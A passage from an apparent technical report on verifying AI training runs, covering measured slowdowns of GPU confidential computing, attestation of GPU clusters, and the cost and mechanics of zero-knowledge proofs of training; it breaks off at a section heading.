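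To validate the emulator, Lee and colleagues compared it with a real H100 in confidential mode, attached to an Intel Xeon Gold 6548Y+. Running times differed by 13 and 16% for two image classifiers and by 1.3% on average for language models. Because the comparison used a single GPU, it couldn't test how well the emulator reproduces encryption between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown in the later experiments. The close match for language models is especially weak evidence, because running them on a single GPU involves sending it so little data that almost any encryption program would have matched.

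The experiments covered the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two sizes of the text-analysis model BERT, and the text generators GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average with encryption as without, and the slowdown ranged from 3.29 times for ResNet-50 to 41.6 times for GPT-2 XL. The average is presumably a geometric mean, since the arithmetic mean of six values with that range would be at least 9.7. On two GPUs, the slowdowns ranged from 1.97 to 16.8 times. On eight, the average slowdown was 16 times. GPT-2 XL's was 81.8 times, with encryption and checking taking up 98.8% of each step.

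Lee and colleagues trace these numbers to the count of cryptographic operations. An all-reduce on g GPUs has 2(g − 1) steps, and at each one a GPU encrypts one chunk and decrypts another. Each all-reduce therefore takes 4 operations per GPU with two GPUs, 12 with four and 28 with eight. The total also depends on the number of all-reduces. PyTorch, the training software they used, collects gradients in buckets and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full, which normally allows more overlap with computation. On four GPUs, ResNet-50's 5 all-reduces per training step take 60 operations per GPU, and GPT-2 XL's 142 take 1,704. Without encryption, the exchanges took up at most 2.6% of GPT-2 XL's training step.

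The number of operations matters so much because each one takes nearly the same time in the emulator, however much data it covers. When Lee and colleagues raised the amount of data per all-reduce from 44 to 246 MB, the cryptographic time per all-reduce rose by only 24%. Going from two GPUs to eight therefore multiplies that time by about seven, although each GPU sends only 1.75 times as much data. With circuits that encrypt data as it crosses the link, the time would depend mainly on the volume of data, and the slowdown would not have to grow this way.

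The small batch sizes also make the GPT-2 results extreme. Because memory was limited, each GPU processed only one short sentence per step, so the GPUs training GPT-2 XL exchanged about 6 GB of gradients after very little arithmetic. In a real training run, each GPU processes thousands of tokens between exchanges, which would reduce the ratio considerably even with the same slow encryption.

The most effective remedy in data-parallel training was a larger bucket. With about 430 MB per all-reduce, GPT-2 XL needed 9 transfers instead of 145. Each transfer had 1.6 times the cryptographic overhead, so the total overhead fell by 90%. A training step still took 1.62 times as long as in ordinary training on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four. (The four-GPU figures are inconsistent, because the paper also reports that the larger bucket made the step 7.31 times faster, which would reduce the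 slowdown only from 41.6 times to 5.7.) A bucket twice that size performed worse, because the number of transfers fell only from 9 to 8 while each one became much slower.

Lee and colleagues also tried arranging the GPUs in a tree instead of a ring. This increased the running time by a factor of 1.81, since the GPUs in the middle of the tree handle more messages and the others have to wait for them. Fully sharded training of GPT-2 XL on two GPUs took only 21% longer with encryption than without. It made five exchanges per step, so the small slowdown is consistent with a delay that depends on the number of operations.

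### Hopper's unencrypted links

A Hopper GPU in ordinary confidential mode blocks other GPUs from reading its protected memory over NVLink. For jobs that need several GPUs, NVIDIA offers a separate mode called Protected PCIe. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how this mode assigns all eight GPUs of a server to one confidential virtual machine. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic between the GPUs.

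NVIDIA removed the NVLink encryption to improve performance and advertises full eight-GPU performance in this mode, but its announcement contains no training measurements. The claim is plausible for exchanges between GPUs, because they use the same links in the same way as in ordinary training. The remaining slowdown should come from the encrypted path to the host, which a run uses little if its state fits on the GPUs.

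Leaving NVLink traffic unencrypted weakens protection. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink, but adds that an attacker may find it difficult to obtain equipment to decode the traffic because NVLink is proprietary. That difficulty may reassure a customer who rents GPUs from a cloud company, but it matters less when a developer owns the servers and might falsify a training run. The developer has months of physical access and can falsify the run by changing the traffic without reading it. Unencrypted traffic has no cryptographic tag that would reveal a change to the gradients.

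### Blackwell's encrypted links

Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt and decrypt NVLink traffic. According to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, these circuits run at or near the speed of the link. Software support came later than the hardware. One user in the thread started a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs and found no NVLink, and a user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with version 590 of the driver. A single confidential virtual machine can use at most eight Blackwell GPUs.

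The most direct evidence on training comes from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. A vendor other than NVIDIA ran the benchmark and has an interest in the results. The researchers trained two models on a server with eight B200s, with encryption on every link. The dense model used tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs, and the mixture-of-experts model used expert parallelism.

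| Model | Ordinary step | Confidential step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, dense, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 1.13 |
| The same model, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 1.24 |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 1.11 |

According to the benchmark, the whole slowdown comes from encrypted exchanges between the GPUs. In a separate test of those exchanges on four B200s, all-reduce bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB/s. The reported loss is 10%, but the two figures imply 16%. Bandwidth for the exchange that expert parallelism uses fell from 149 to 130 GB/s, a 13% loss. Small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

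Lost bandwidth alone can't explain the 8-bit run's slowdown of 1.24. An all-reduce with 16% less bandwidth takes 19% longer, so even a step consisting only of all-reduces would have a slowdown of 1.19. Bandwidth alone could explain the 16-bit run's slowdown only if the GPUs spent about 70% of an ordinary step waiting for exchanges, which is a lot even with tensor parallelism across eight GPUs. The longer delay for small messages probably adds to the slowdown. Kernel launches may too, because the benchmark found them slower in an eight-GPU confidential system than on a single GPU. Confidential mode also disables multicast, which lets the NVLink switches copy one message to several GPUs, so programs that use it must switch to another method.

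The benchmark's explanation for the 8-bit result is that simpler arithmetic shortens the computation, so the unchanged traffic makes up a larger share of the step. This doesn't match its measurements, in which the ordinary 8-bit step was slightly longer than the 16-bit one. With only one pair of times per configuration, the cause remains unclear. The 16-bit and mixture-of-experts results are close to each other, so a slowdown of 10 to 15% seems reasonable to expect for similar training on one Blackwell server.

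These slowdowns are far smaller than those in the emulation because dedicated circuits replaced the slow encryption programs and because the dense model did about 14 seconds of work per step instead of processing one sentence. Lee and colleagues' results are useful as a warning about encrypting this traffic in software, but they are a poor guide to how much Blackwell will slow down.

How the developer divides the model probably matters too. The B200 benchmark measured how fast two models responded to requests with long inputs, and processing an input resembles the forward pass of training. One model used tensor parallelism, and its slowdown from confidential mode grew from 9.0% with 4,000-token inputs to 14.5% with 32,000-token inputs. The other avoided tensor parallelism in its attention layers, and its slowdown shrank from 11.1% to 1.9%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models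 differed in size and ran on different numbers of GPUs. But the result fits the account of traffic above, since tensor parallelism sends more activations as the text gets longer.

*Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports NVIDIA's own tests of Blackwell servers. On the B300, a model with 397 billion parameters lost 1.0 to 7.5% of its throughput in confidential mode. The tests cover only inference.

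### Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area from a server to a rack. It connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs and, according to VentureBeat, encrypts every bus between them, including all of NVLink. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

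Protecting more GPUs together would help training because more of the traffic could stay on links with hardware encryption. On Blackwell, a job with more than eight GPUs has to span several confidential virtual machines. On Vera Rubin, an all-reduce among 72 GPUs could use encrypted NVLink throughout. If encryption again reduced bandwidth by 16%, the all-reduce would take 19% longer, but much of it could overlap with the backward pass.

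That estimate relies on a Blackwell measurement because nobody outside NVIDIA appears to have published one for Vera Rubin. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance comparable to that of unencrypted models. NVIDIA made a similar promise about Blackwell's NVLink encryption, but training on eight B200s took 11 to 24% longer.

In October 2026, NVIDIA also announced Confidential Bare Metal. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that it lets developers of frontier models run sensitive jobs on cloud companies' dedicated servers, with hardware-based isolation and attestation. It is meant to protect a developer's model from the owner of the servers. The announcement shows that NVIDIA expects frontier developers to use confidential mode, but it gives no evidence of how fast they will be able to train.

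### Traffic between servers

A run with thousands of GPUs has to send data over a network as well as over NVLink. Normally, GPUDirect RDMA lets the network card read from and write to the GPU's memory directly. In the B200 benchmark, confidential mode blocked this, so data had to go from the sending GPU to its host processor, across the network to the receiving GPU's host processor, and then to the receiving GPU.

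Data on this route are encrypted and decrypted three times, and the host CPUs perform four of the six operations. The first GPU encrypts the data and its host decrypts them. The host then encrypts them again for the network, because the network card and cables lie outside the TEE. The second host decrypts them and encrypts them once more for its own GPU, which decrypts them. Lee and colleagues expect this CPU work to become the main bottleneck once training extends beyond one server.

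A rough calculation shows how much time it could take. An efficient program first combines gradients inside each server, so that each of the eight GPUs holds one eighth of the result, or 1.75 GB for the model with 14 GB of gradients. Each GPU then runs an all-reduce with its counterparts in the other servers and sends at most 3.5 GB. This takes 0.07 seconds on an ordinary network connection of 50 GB/s per GPU. It takes 0.35 seconds at 10 GB/s, which is about the best single-process speed of the encrypted path on Blackwell, and 0.9 seconds at 4 GB/s.

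In the earlier example, the backward pass lasts 1.1 seconds and could in principle hide all three. But encrypted copies are hard to overlap with computation. If none of the exchange overlapped, the 1.7-second step would take 21% longer at 10 GB/s and 52% longer at 4 GB/s. The real slowdown could be higher than this, since the estimate leaves out network encryption and assumes the host can serve all eight GPUs at full speed.

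Two developments could reduce the load on the CPUs. The first is NVIDIA's DOCA software, which NVIDIA claims provides end-to-end network encryption at up to 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s), according to Tech Edition. But if the network card does the encrypting, it has to receive the data unencrypted, so an outsider would also need to trust the card and check its attestation. The second is TDISP, which could let GPUDirect RDMA work inside the protected area if both the GPU and the network card supported it. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the CPU must also support TDISP, and that any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must pass the encrypted traffic through.

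No published study appears to have measured confidential training across several GPU servers. Lee and colleagues tested at most eight GPUs, and the B200 benchmark excluded traffic between servers. Any slowdown figure for a larger cluster is therefore an estimate from measurements on one server.

### Attesting a cluster

An outsider has to check every machine that takes part in the run. An all-reduce adds up contributions from all GPUs, and the sum doesn't show which GPU each part came from. A single unattested server could contribute gradients from undeclared data, and the attested servers would apply them to the weights.

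On a server with eight GPUs, the check covers a report from the CPU and one from each GPU. In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, it also covers the configuration of the NVLink switches. In a design that NVIDIA publishes for deploying models, a separate key service releases an encrypted model's key only after the check succeeds.

A developer could extend the same idea to a cluster. Each server that passes the check would receive a credential and exchange gradients only with other servers that hold one. A cluster of 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each would need 1,000 reports on virtual machines and 8,000 on GPUs. The servers would also have to combine their records of the run, because in data-parallel training each server reads only part of the dataset. A signed statement about the whole dataset needs the hashes from every server and the order in which the run used the data.

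Even if every report is genuine, the outsider needs to know which parts belong together. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could pass a challenge to a genuine GPU in another building and present its answer as that of the machine doing the training. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, list such relay attacks, and the substitution of one component for another, among the problems the industry still has to solve. Their talk also covers NVIDIA's method for running confidential computing on several machines and the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches in a Vera Rubin rack as one system.

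Attestation adds little to running time because it normally happens once, at startup. Long runs restart when hardware fails, though, and a replacement server needs its own attestation. The B200 benchmark did not measure how long attestation takes. If it took one minute and the run restarted every three hours (both invented figures), it would add about 0.6% to training time.

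## Why proving a training step costs far more than running it

Confidential mode does not change the arithmetic of training and adds work only where data leave a chip. A zero-knowledge proof adds a second computation, in which the prover restates each operation of the training step as an equation and shows that all the equations hold. The matrix multiplications that take up most of an ordinary step are among the operations that take the least work to prove. Most of the prover's work comes from committing to numbers, rounding them and applying non-linear functions. All of the prover's work uses a kind of arithmetic that AI chips do slowly.

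### From a training step to equations

Most proof systems for machine learning work in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some large prime p. Sums and products wrap around at p, so −8 becomes p − 8. Field arithmetic is exact but has no fractions or rounding. Translating a program into equations over a field is called arithmetisation.

The translation starts by multiplying every real number by a fixed scale and dropping any remaining fraction. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale of 2¹⁶ and keeps all numbers between −32,768 and 32,768, so that each scaled number fits in 32 bits. The example below uses a scale of 16 to keep the numbers short.

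The example network has two weights. It multiplies its input by w₁, applies the ReLU function (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and multiplies the result by w₂. The loss is half the squared error. The input is 1.5 (24 as a scaled integer), the target is 0.25 (4), w₁ is 0.8125 (13) and w₂ is −0.5 (−8). The learning rate is ¼.

Multiplying two numbers that are each scaled by 16 applies the scale twice, so the program has to divide the product by 16 and round. Finite-field arithmetic has no rounding division, so the prover supplies a quotient and a remainder that must satisfy product = 16 × quotient + remainder.

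| Operation | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 24 × 13 = 16 × 19 + 8 | 19 |
| ReLU | (1 − 0) × 19 = 19 | 19 |
| Second layer | 19 × (−8) = 16 × (−10) + 8 | −10 |
| Error | −10 − 4 = −14 | −14 |
| Gradient for w₂ | −14 × 19 = 16 × (−17) + 6 | −17 |
| Gradient passed back | −14 × (−8) = 16 × 7 + 0 | 7 |
| ReLU, backward | (1 − 0) × 7 = 7 | 7 |
| Gradient for w₁ | 7 × 24 = 16 × 10 + 8 | 10 |
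| Update of w₁ | 10 = 4 × 2 + 2, then 13 − 2 = 11 | 11 |
| Update of w₂ | −17 = 4 × (−5) + 3, then −8 + 5 = −3 | −3 |

The new weights are 11 and −3, which represent 0.6875 and −0.1875. Exact arithmetic would give about 0.651 and −0.238, and a scale of 2¹⁶ would come much closer to those values.

The step multiplies weights, inputs and gradients only five times but rounds seven times. Each rounding introduces two new numbers, a quotient and a remainder, and the prover has to show that both lie in the permitted range. Otherwise a dishonest prover could write 24 × 13 = 16 × 0 + 312 and claim that the layer's output is 0. Limiting only the remainder is not enough, because in a finite field the equation 312 = 16q + 5 also has a solution, with an enormous q. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) describes these range checks in two widely used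 tools and studies how to remove the redundant ones without letting false statements through.

The zero in the two ReLU rows is a sign bit, which would be 1 if the number were negative. To show that the bit is correct, Sun and colleagues have the prover split the number into its bits. Every bit b must satisfy b × (b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do, and the bits, each multiplied by its place value, must add up to the number.

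In a real network, most of these equations are between matrices. If A holds a layer's inputs for the whole batch, W its weights and G the gradient at its output, the layer needs three products:

Z = A × W (forward pass),
gradient for W = Aᵀ × G,
gradient for A = G × Wᵀ.

The superscript ᵀ means that rows and columns change places.

The prover first commits to the batch, the old weights, the new weights and certain intermediate values. It then receives random numbers that decide which combinations of the equations it must prove. If it knew these numbers before committing, it could choose false values that happen to pass. The proof of the next step uses the commitment to this step's new weights, 11 and −3, as the commitment to its old weights, so nobody can swap in other weights between steps. Once training has produced all the values, these shared commitments also let the prover work on the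 steps in any order.

### The sum-check protocol for a matrix product

A verifier who directly recomputed the product of two n × n matrices would need n³ multiplications. The sum-check protocol replaces this with a check at a few random points. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) gives a particularly efficient version for matrix multiplication.

The entries of a 2 × 2 matrix A have row and column numbers that are each 0 or 1. The protocol extends the matrix to a function that also has values between and beyond its entries:

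Ã(r, s) = (1 − r)(1 − s)A₀₀ + (1 − r)sA₀₁ + r(1 − s)A₁₀ + rsA₁₁.

At r = 0 and s = 1, for instance, only A₀₁ remains. Thaler's protocol relies on the fact that if D = A × B, then for every r and s in the field,

D̃(r, s) = Ã(r, 0) × B̃(0, s) + Ã(r, 1) × B̃(1, s).

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product D has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

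1. The verifier picks r = 3 and s = 2 at random and computes D̃(3, 2) = 2×19 − 4×22 − 3×43 + 6×50 = 121.
2. The prover sends the polynomial g(X) = Ã(3, X) × B̃(X, 2) = (7 + X)(7 + 2X) = 49 + 21X + 2X². The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121.
3. The verifier picks X = 5 at random and computes g(5) = 204. It then evaluates the input matrices at the same point and confirms that Ã(3, 5) × B̃(5, 2) = 12 × 17 = 204.

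If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, the first step would have given 127. The prover would then have needed a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 sum to 127. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at two points at most, so the check at a random X in the last step would almost certainly expose the false one. With Thaler's prime, 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance that it passes that check is below one in 10¹⁸.

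For n × n matrices, the sum has n terms. Each round of the protocol halves the number of terms, so the protocol takes log₂ n rounds, or ten for a 1,024 × 1,024 product.

In a proof of training, the verifier may not see A or B and so cannot do the last step alone. The prover uses a polynomial commitment to prove the value of Ã at one point without revealing anything else about the matrix. The product D is usually secret too. Its value at the random point comes from the check on whichever operation used D as an input, so the proof works backwards through the computation. Freivalds' older and simpler test multiplies both sides by a random vector, but Thaler points out that the prover would have to send every intermediate matrix.

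### Why matrix products need not dominate

The prover has to compute the product anyway as part of training, and the extra work is small. To prepare the sum, the prover combines the n rows of A into a single row, which takes about n² multiplications, and does the same with the columns of B. The rounds take a small multiple of n multiplications. The extra work totals about 2n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the product. For n = 1,024, that is 2.1 million multiplications on top of 1.07 billion, or 0.2%.

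Thaler's measurements fit the trend. At n = 1,024, ordinary integer multiplication took 2.17 seconds and the prover's extra work took 0.03 seconds, or 1.4% as long. At n = 2,048, the share fell to 0.7%. A more general protocol, which treats every multiplication and addition as a separate gate in a circuit, had far higher overhead. At n = 512, its prover took 37.85 seconds, compared with 6.07 seconds to evaluate the circuit.

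The batch size matters as well. Multiplying a batch of b rows by an n × m weight matrix takes bnm multiplications, and the proof adds about bn + nm, so the relative overhead is

1/b + 1/m.

A language model's batch has thousands of tokens, which makes both terms tiny. But for a single row, the proof needs at least as many multiplications as the product. This part of the proof therefore adds proportionally less computation to training than to answering one short query.

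Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that the matrix arithmetic takes up little of the proving time. Going from 16 to 64 images per batch quadruples that arithmetic, but it raised the time to prove a single step only from 6.0 to 6.2 seconds. Most of the work evidently did not depend on batch size. It probably went into commitments to the network's 10 million weights and their gradients, although the researchers do not break down the time.

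### Committing to weights and activations

Zero-knowledge proofs of training often use Pedersen commitments or a relative of them. To commit to the numbers m₁ to m_d, the prover computes

C = rH + m₁G₁ + m₂G₂ + … + m_dG_d,

where r is random and H and the Gs are fixed, public points on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together under a special rule. Nobody knows an efficient way to find different numbers that give the same C.

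Adding these points takes a lot of arithmetic, which *ZKProphet* (Verma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied on NVIDIA GPUs. On one of the curves tested, a coordinate has 377 bits, so a GPU stores it as twelve 32-bit pieces. Multiplying two coordinates takes 144 products of pieces, not counting the work of reducing the result modulo the prime. Adding two points takes about ten such multiplications. The standard algorithm cuts each committed number into slices of, for example, 23 bits and does one point addition per slice. A 32-bit number then needs two additions, or about 2,900 multiplications of 32-bit pieces.

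That is a rough minimum, but it shows that committing to activations adds much more work than committing to weights. With 100,000 tokens in a batch, training uses each weight in about 300,000 multiplications, so committing to the weight and its gradient adds little by comparison. An activation is the output of a layer for one token. If it enters a layer with 4,096 outputs, training performs about 12,000 multiplications for it in the three matrix products, and committing to the activation and its gradient takes about 5,800 more. Larger batches do not reduce this ratio, because every extra token adds its own activations.

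A proof of training also needs new commitments at every step, because every update changes the weights. Liang and colleagues, who prove only a finished model's loss, can commit to the weights once and reuse the commitment in every audit. Fine-tuning with LoRA needs new commitments only for the small added matrices. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves LoRA fine-tuning, including the gradients and the updates.

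### Field arithmetic on AI chips

A modern GPU gets most of its training speed from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices of low-precision floating-point numbers. Verma and colleagues found that the field operations behind a proof run entirely on the GPU's 32-bit integer units and use neither the tensor cores nor the floating-point units. A field multiplication took about 2,660 clock cycles on average across eight GPUs from several generations, with almost no improvement in newer designs.

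Proving speed depended mainly on how many processor blocks a GPU has. The L40S, which has 24.6% more of them than the H100, ran the multiplication benchmark 1.5 times as fast, although the H100 is more powerful for training. If new GPUs keep gaining speed mostly in their tensor cores, training will speed up faster than proving, so the prover overhead will grow.

These figures apply to the very large numbers in elliptic-curve commitments. Verma and colleagues also studied Groth16, a proof system in which a Fourier transform over the field takes up to 91% of the time on a GPU. A sum-check on matrices needs no such transform and can work in a smaller field. But even in Thaler's 61-bit field, multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices took 9.11 seconds on a CPU, 4.2 times as long as with ordinary 64-bit integers.

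*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), which concerns a different kind of cryptographic computation, plans to use the same field on GPUs. Its cost model assumes that exact field arithmetic takes only 1.25 times as long as 64-bit integer arithmetic, but the GPU test meant to calibrate that figure has not been run. The design excludes tensor cores unless someone proves that splitting the numbers into smaller pieces gives exact results.

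### Rounding, non-linear functions and lookup tables

Checking a range bit by bit multiplies the number of values to commit to. At Sun and colleagues' scale, a product before rounding needs about 48 bits. Each activation has one such product in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, so it needs about 96 bits. Their network has eight hidden layers of 1,024 units, so a batch of 64 produces 524,288 activations and about 50 million bits, five times the number of weights. With thousands of examples per batch, that ratio would be far higher.

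Newer systems mostly use lookup arguments instead. A lookup argument proves that every number in a secret list appears somewhere in a public table. To show that a number has at most 32 bits, the prover splits it into two 16-bit pieces and looks up each in a table of the numbers from 0 to 65,535, so two lookups replace 32 bits. *FairZK* (2025), a system for proving that a model is fair, uses such lookups for its range checks, and its paper describes the method as common in recent proof systems.

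One widely used lookup argument, LogUp, turns the question into a comparison of two sums. If a₁ to a_k are the secret numbers and the table entry t_j occurs m_j times among them, then

1/(X − a₁) + … + 1/(X − a_k) = m₁/(X − t₁) + … + m_N/(X − t_N).

The prover commits to the counts m₁ to m_N, the verifier then picks X at random, and a sum-check verifies that the two sides of the equation are equal. If some a is missing from the table, no term on the right can match its term on the left, so the equation fails for nearly every X. The prover's work grows with the number of lookups plus the size of the table.

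The same method works for functions such as tanh. The table then lists input-output pairs, and the prover shows that each pair from its own computation is in the table. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) uses LogUp this way for tanh and softmax when proving the training of recurrent neural networks, which read a text one symbol at a time.

Tables grow quickly with precision. A function of a 16-bit input needs 65,536 entries, and one of a 32-bit input would need 4.3 billion. Designers therefore approximate the function, break it into parts or avoid computing it. For example, language models often need the inverse square root of a number x. The prover can supply the answer y and show that y × y × x is close enough to 1, which takes only multiplications and a range check. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), the zkGPT system handles some non-linear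 functions through inverse relations like this one.

A layer has far fewer activations than multiplications, so ordinary training spends little time on non-linear functions. In a proof, the sum-check handles the few thousand multiplications behind each activation with very little added work, but each activation still needs its own commitments and lookups.

### Memory for intermediate values

A training program can discard a layer's activations once the backward pass has used them, but the prover has to keep or recompute them until it has proved the equations that contain them. Each number also takes more space, 32 bytes as an element of a 256-bit field compared with two bytes in 16-bit floating point. The fixed points used for the commitments need additional memory, and Verma and colleagues put one set of 67 million points at 6 GiB.

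The choice of proof system can greatly increase this overhead. A general circuit for multiplying two n × n matrices stores all n³ intermediate results, while Thaler's specialized protocol needs little more than the matrices themselves. In *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*, Cong, Chow and colleagues (2026) say that turning large networks into general circuits takes a prohibitive amount of memory, and they write their equations directly in terms of matrices.

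Memory also limits how much a prover can gain by combining training steps. Sun and colleagues stack matching operations from different layers and steps and prove a random combination of them with a single sum-check. Proving time per step fell as they combined more steps, up to 16. Beyond that, the GPU's memory was full, and the time spent moving data in and out cancelled any further gain. Combining a whole training run would require keeping the weights from every step.

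### Recursive proofs

Without further measures, the verifier receives a separate proof for every step. Suppose each proof is 1 MB and takes 0.1 seconds to check. For the 3.3-million-step run in the earlier example, the verifier would download 3.3 TB of proofs and spend almost four days checking them.

A recursive proof replaces the series of proofs with a single one. At step t, the prover proves both that the update from the old weights to the new ones was correct and that it holds a valid proof for the first t − 1 steps. The final proof therefore covers the entire run, and the verifier never sees the earlier proofs. The prover can delete old steps as it goes and doesn't need to know in advance how long training will last.

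At every step, the prover must also prove that it holds a valid earlier proof. To do this, it writes the verifier's procedure as equations and proves those too. That procedure contains hashes and elliptic-curve operations, which are awkward to express in finite-field arithmetic. If each step takes 100 seconds to prove and the extra equations take another 20, the whole run takes 20% longer to prove.

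Much of the research is on reducing this extra work. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, proves each step with a sum-check and uses commitments that the prover can merge across steps, so less of the verifier's work has to be written as equations. For a network with 10 million weights, its prover was 43 times faster than one using general-purpose recursion and needed at least 224 times less memory. The final proof is 1.36 MB and takes 103 milliseconds to check.

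Li and Fan's system combines the commitments and proofs from all steps in a Merkle tree, a structure of nested hashes. It was 8.5 times faster than a general recursive proof method and used 11.6 times less memory, but these figures don't measure the overhead relative to ordinary training. The proof is 165 kilobytes and takes 20 milliseconds to check.

### Fixed-point proofs and floating-point training

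The equations so far describe fixed-point training, in which numbers are evenly spaced. Developers of large models train in floating point, usually with 16 bits and increasingly with 8 or 4 for some operations. Floating-point numbers have an exponent, so they are close together near zero and farther apart at large values, which suits gradients because they can be tiny. In fixed point with a scale of 2¹⁶, adjacent numbers are about 0.000015 apart, so a smaller change to a weight rounds either to zero or up to that size.

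Floating-point results also depend on the order of operations. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. GPUs usually compute long sums in 32-bit precision, which makes the errors much smaller but does not remove them. *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (2025) explains that GPU programs legitimately reorder sums and merge operations, and that the timing of parallel threads can change the order from one run to the next.

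Chips also differ in their arithmetic. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) describes the usual way to multiply and add in BF16, which rounds the result to 32 bits and then to 16. The second rounding occasionally changes the last digit, and makers of AI chips do not all handle very small numbers the same way. In *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) determined by experiment how NVIDIA's matrix units round and how precisely they hold running sums. They found that the RTX-3060, a consumer GPU, behaves the same way as the A100, a data-centre GPU. An exact proof would need this information for every chip in the run.

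A fixed-point proof therefore does not match weights from an ordinary training run. The developer could train in fixed point, at the risk of a slower run or a worse model. It could also ask the verifier to tolerate small differences, but these add up. If each step could shift a weight by one fixed-point unit of 2⁻¹⁶, a dishonest prover could in the worst case move that weight by about 50 over 3.3 million steps, far more than the size of a typical weight.

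The remaining option is to prove the floating-point arithmetic exactly. A single addition then requires equations for comparing exponents, shifting digits and rounding. *ZKBoost* (2026), which proves the training of decision trees, puts the number at hundreds to thousands of equations per floating-point operation and uses fixed point for that reason. The added work is even greater for neural networks, because Thaler's shortcut requires a matrix product to be an exact sum of products in a field. Rounding each addition breaks that identity, so the prover has to account for all n³ multiplications and additions one by one.

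Lower precision could make the multiplications easier to prove. An 8-bit format has at most 256 values, so a table of 65,536 entries covers every possible product, and a 4-bit format needs only 256 entries. But the hardware still adds those products at higher precision, and the prover has to reproduce the rounding in the sums unless they happen to be exact.

### Attempts to close the gap

Most systems still accept a mismatch between the model's arithmetic and the proof's. *ZKTorch* (2025), which generates proofs of ordinary models' outputs, approximates floating-point numbers in fixed point, as its predecessors did. The small numerical differences are usually harmless when a model answers queries, but they can accumulate in training because each step starts from the result of the last one.

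*Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for proving that a model's answers were computed correctly in 64-bit floating point. The prover computes each non-linear function normally and passes the result to the next layer. For the proof, it also computes a simple polynomial approximation and shows that the two results differ by only a small relative error. GELU, a function common in language models, needs a 70-entry table and a few thousand equations per use, up to a thousand times fewer than earlier methods would need at this precision. The system is still slower than fixed-point ones and does not cover training. If it were applied to millions of training steps, the small errors it allows could also accumulate.

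*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes proving only samples of the computation. During training, the developer publishes hashes of six tensors per layer at every step. An auditor later picks random steps for the developer to rerun, and the proof checks selected entries against the hashes and the GPU's exact BF16 and 32-bit operations. An independent device on the network records the traffic between servers so the developer can't invent a run.

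Sampling avoids proving all n³ operations, but it reliably catches cheating only when enough of them are affected. If 1% of the entries are wrong, 500 random samples have a 0.7% chance of missing them all. If one entry in a million is wrong, the same number of samples will almost always miss it.

The scheme also requires training to give identical results every time. In the researchers' tests, enforcing this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. Tensor parallelism is harder, because existing settings that fix the order of large all-reduces cut bandwidth by 64 to 89%. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B without tensor parallelism, the researchers estimate a total overhead of 2 to 10%. This is not directly comparable with an earlier estimate by others of about 500,000 times for proofs of training, because it covers only what the developer does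 during training. It leaves out the time to produce the proofs, and nobody has yet built the floating-point components needed to produce them. The researchers expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list thirteen open problems.

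## Measured costs of zero-knowledge training proofs

Researchers have measured proofs of training for a logistic regression, for neural networks with 10 to 12 million weights, and for single fine-tuning steps of language models with up to 13 billion weights. For full training of a neural network, proving a step took about 2,000 to 900,000 times as long as running it would take on a GPU sustaining 10¹³ FLOP per second. The range is wide partly because the systems prove different things and were run on different machines.

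*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) groups existing systems by what they prove: that a model produced a certain output, that each training step updated the weights correctly, or that the training had some property. The second group is the most relevant to the cost of proving training. It includes proofs of whole runs, of separate steps, and of fine-tuning that leaves most weights unchanged.

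### Logistic regression

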